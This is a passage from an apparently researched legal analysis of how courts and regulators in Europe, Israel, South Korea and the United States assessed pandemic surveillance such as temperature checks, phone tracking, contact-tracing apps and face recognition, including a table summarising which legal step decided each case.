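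All three companies had some success on appeal. On 7 December 2022 the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, annulled the decision against Ambuce Rescue Team, including the fine. It reduced Charleroi's fine to €25,000. According to a note on the published decision, it also partly annulled the decision against Brussels Airport, but the note does not give the effect on the €200,000 fine. The EDPB's summary covers Ambuce's successful appeal but does not mention any change to the airport's fine, so these sources do not establish how much the airport finally had to pay.

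### Phone tracking: a statute, and then limits

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools*, adopted on 21 April 2020, deal with using data to model how people move during a lockdown and to warn people who have been near a patient.

Phone companies could pass on location data for modelling if they had made it anonymous or, for data not needed to carry calls, if the user consented. Governments could depart from this only through a necessary and proportionate law. The EDPB considered data anonymous only if nobody could single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something new about them. It warned that one person's movements over a long period cannot be made fully anonymous, citing research by de Montjoye's team.

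The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) called large-scale monitoring of people's locations or contacts "a grave intrusion into their privacy", which only voluntary use could justify. It said people who declined a contact tracing app should suffer no disadvantage. Its guidelines recommended recording proximity instead of location, keeping the records on the phone, and deleting or anonymising personal data after the crisis. They also required the purpose of data processing to be narrow enough to exclude law enforcement. If officials had applied that limit to the Luca app, it would have ruled out the police requests for check-in data.

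A health authority could use its public task, rather than consent, as the legal basis for a voluntary app, provided that a law set out the purpose, the limits on reuse and who was responsible. The EDPB also wanted the law to include criteria for shutting the app down, and India's sunset clause fell short on this point.

Israel used compulsory tracking by its security service. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, decided on 26 April 2020, the Supreme Court considered whether the government could assign this work under the service's existing statute, which allowed extra tasks vital to national security. The judges held that a severe and immediate danger to the public could qualify, but only for a short time. To continue the tracking beyond the end of April, the government had to begin passing a law. The judges also required infected journalists' consent to tracking, to protect their sources.

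Parliament passed a law that summer, and tracking resumed. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel and others challenged the law. The Supreme Court ruled again on 1 March 2021, leaving the law in place but ending general use of the tool from 14 March. From then on, the service could track contacts only for patients who did not cooperate with human tracers or reported no contacts.

Israeli judges ruled on the legal basis for phone tracking in 2020 and on its proportionality in 2021. In the second ruling, they found that tracking everybody's phones was no longer acceptable when tracers could interview most patients, but they allowed it for cases where interviews failed. Phone data also added the most in those cases, since the two methods had often found different people. Unusually, the judges had an estimate of how many people were wrongly quarantined.

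On 25 April 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the provision that let health authorities obtain the personal details of infected people and suspected contacts from phone companies. One of the people whose phones had connected to masts near the Itaewon nightclubs in 2020 had challenged the collection of their data. The court found the power justified by the need to act quickly against an epidemic, and pointed to limits such as the duty to destroy the data afterwards.

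The court did not decide whether the Itaewon search itself was lawful, because the search had ended long before. The ruling therefore leaves open whether collecting the details of tens of thousands of people was proportionate when the search found so few infections.

### Face recognition in public places

The leading European judgment on live face recognition, *Glukhin v. Russia*, concerned a protest before the pandemic. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration that used an object.

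The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 4 July 2023 that Russia had violated a protester's rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had provided no official record of using face recognition, but the judges inferred its use from how quickly police had found him. They strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, because it set hardly any limits on when police could use the technology or whom they could target. They decided the case on necessity, finding that using such an intrusive tool against a peaceful protester who endangered nobody did not meet a pressing social need and could discourage others from protesting.

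The judgment does not settle whether Moscow's watch list of travellers was lawful, because enforcing quarantine would be a stronger aim than the one in that case. The court's criticism of Russian law would still apply, since the watch list used the same cameras under much the same rules. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, which limits the ruling's practical effect there.

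The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places since February 2025. Police may still use it to search for victims of certain crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Breaking quarantine is not a listed crime, so a European police force would struggle to justify a system like Moscow's unless it argued that an infected person was an imminent threat to life.

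The ban covers only law enforcement. A health agency that wanted to identify people at a station entrance would generally need a specific law or people's freely given consent, because the GDPR restricts the use of biometric data. The AI Act would also class the system as high-risk. Operators of such systems must assign people to oversee them, and at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which would be hard at a busy gate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026.

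The EU AI Act does not class face verification as high-risk. In exceptional cases, to protect life and health, a national authority can also allow a high-risk system into use before it has passed its conformity assessment. Health bodies that rely on either provision still need a legal basis. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on airport face checks applies the GDPR to that question. China's 2025 measures would require a city to show that face recognition cameras in public places served public security.

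### The United States

Congress considered several pandemic privacy bills and passed none. In May 2020, Republican senators introduced the COVID-19 Consumer Data Protection Act, and Democrats introduced the Public Health Emergency Privacy Act. The Exposure Notification Privacy Act, a bipartisan bill on contact tracing apps, followed in June. The parties disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether people should be able to sue. The Republican bill excluded data from employee screening, so it would not have covered the most common temperature checks in the United States.

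Federal health privacy law binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it normally does not cover a shop or stadium that logs visitors' temperatures.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces disability law at work, treats a temperature check as a medical examination. Employers may normally require medical examinations of staff only when they are job-related and necessary for the business. In March 2020 the Commission allowed employers to take temperatures because health authorities had confirmed that the virus was spreading in communities. It warned that some infected people have no fever, but did not make permission depend on how many cases the checks would find. Employers had to keep the results confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files.

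Workers in Illinois also sued over face scans under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. In *Naughton v. Amazon.com* (2022), a federal judge refused to dismiss a warehouse worker's suit alleging that Amazon had scanned workers' faces during health checks before their shifts. In *Trio v. Turing Video* (2022), another federal judge let a worker's claim proceed against the maker of a face-scanning temperature kiosk.

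These rulings established only that the allegations, if true, could amount to violations. The outcome of such a case depends heavily on what the machine does, since one that only locates a forehead may never compute a face template. Apple successfully argued in *Barnett* that users collect their own data on their own phones, but an employer with a kiosk at the door cannot use that defence. An employer that obtained its workers' written releases could, however, go on scanning even if the kiosk never detected a fever, because the Illinois law does not require the collection to be worthwhile.

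### Which step decided each case

Few of these bodies went through every step of the proportionality test, and none rejected the aim of controlling the epidemic.

| Decision | Result | What decided it | Was effectiveness examined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisses, fixed camera, 2020 | Allowed | The GDPR did not apply | No |
| Lisses, school cameras, 2020 | Stopped | No legal text, free consent or impact assessment | No, only noted as disputed |
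| German authorities, 2020 | Public checks not permissible | Weak evidence and milder alternatives | Yes |
| Israel, April 2020 | Allowed briefly | Need for a statute | Little |
| Israel, March 2021 | Restricted | Less intrusive option for most patients | In part |
| Brussels Airport, 2022 | Fined, then partly annulled | No adequate law | Only through the protocol's wording |
| Charleroi airport, 2022 | Fined, then reduced | No adequate law | Apparently not |
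| *Glukhin v. Russia*, 2023 | Violation | Not necessary in a democratic society | Not in a health setting |
| South Korea, 2024 | Power upheld | Justified by epidemic control, with limits | Only in general terms |

Courts have good reasons to start with the legal basis. A measure without one fails whatever its results, judges can assess a written protocol more reliably than a thermal camera, and urgent cases leave little time for experts. But this approach lets a government fix an unlawful check by issuing a better text, as France did for air travel. Bioy notes that in the Lisses case the Conseil d'État applied only EU data rules, not the proportionality test under the European Convention, although the lower court had been asked to apply that test. He thinks the cameras would probably have passed it because they stored nothing, but that excluding pupils would have been harder to defend.

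### Should an emergency loosen the test?

Lawyers disagreed about how much freedom governments should have in an epidemic. Siatitsa and Kouvakas (2020), who worked for Privacy International, argued in May 2020 that blanket phone tracking would violate the European Convention on Human Rights even in an epidemic. Location records show where people live, whom they meet and what they do. In cases on secret surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights had therefore required strict necessity, a higher standard than ordinary necessity. Blanket tracking covers everybody, because officials can't know in advance who will be infected.

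Siatitsa and Kouvakas added that tracking would work only if it covered nearly the whole population, which was impossible because not everyone owns or carries a phone. They thought Bluetooth could achieve a similar result with less intrusion. They did not expect a formal derogation, by which a state suspends some Convention rights in an emergency, to protect governments much from the court.

The argument about coverage has not held up well, because England's Bluetooth app and Israel's phone tracking both found infected people without covering the whole population. The English result supports the other argument, that a less intrusive tool can work. But Israel's voluntary app had few users, and an alternative that people won't install is not equally effective. The court also might not apply its strictest standard, because a health programme that a government announces and parliament debates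 is different from secret surveillance of suspects.

Bassan (2022), in *A Proportionality-Based Framework for Government Regulation of Digital Tracing Apps*, accepts that emergencies relax the usual safeguards and that governments may partly suspend some rights. But she wants officials to apply the full proportionality test to each policy and to compare the policy with alternatives such as human tracing or staying at home.

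She complains that privacy lawyers concentrated on the design of tracing apps and paid too little attention to whether governments should rely on them at all. An app can protect its users' data perfectly and still leave out people without smartphones, or give private companies a lasting role in public health. She concludes that apps were less proportionate than traditional contact tracing. This underrates what apps added when tracers were overwhelmed, as the English figures suggest. Human tracers also learn names, meetings and private relationships. Her method is still useful, because it would have made officials compare fever cameras with tests or quarantine before buying them.

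The Belgian regulator took the emergency into account when it set the fines, but not when it decided whether the airports had broken the law. Israel's judges treated the emergency as a reason to let the government act first and legislate within weeks. That approach depends on courts ruling while the measure is still in use. The first Israeli judgment came less than six weeks after the tracking began, and the Lisses order came ten weeks after the town deployed its cameras. The Belgian fines came more than a year after the airport checks had ended, and the South Korean ruling was issued almost four years after the Itaewon search.
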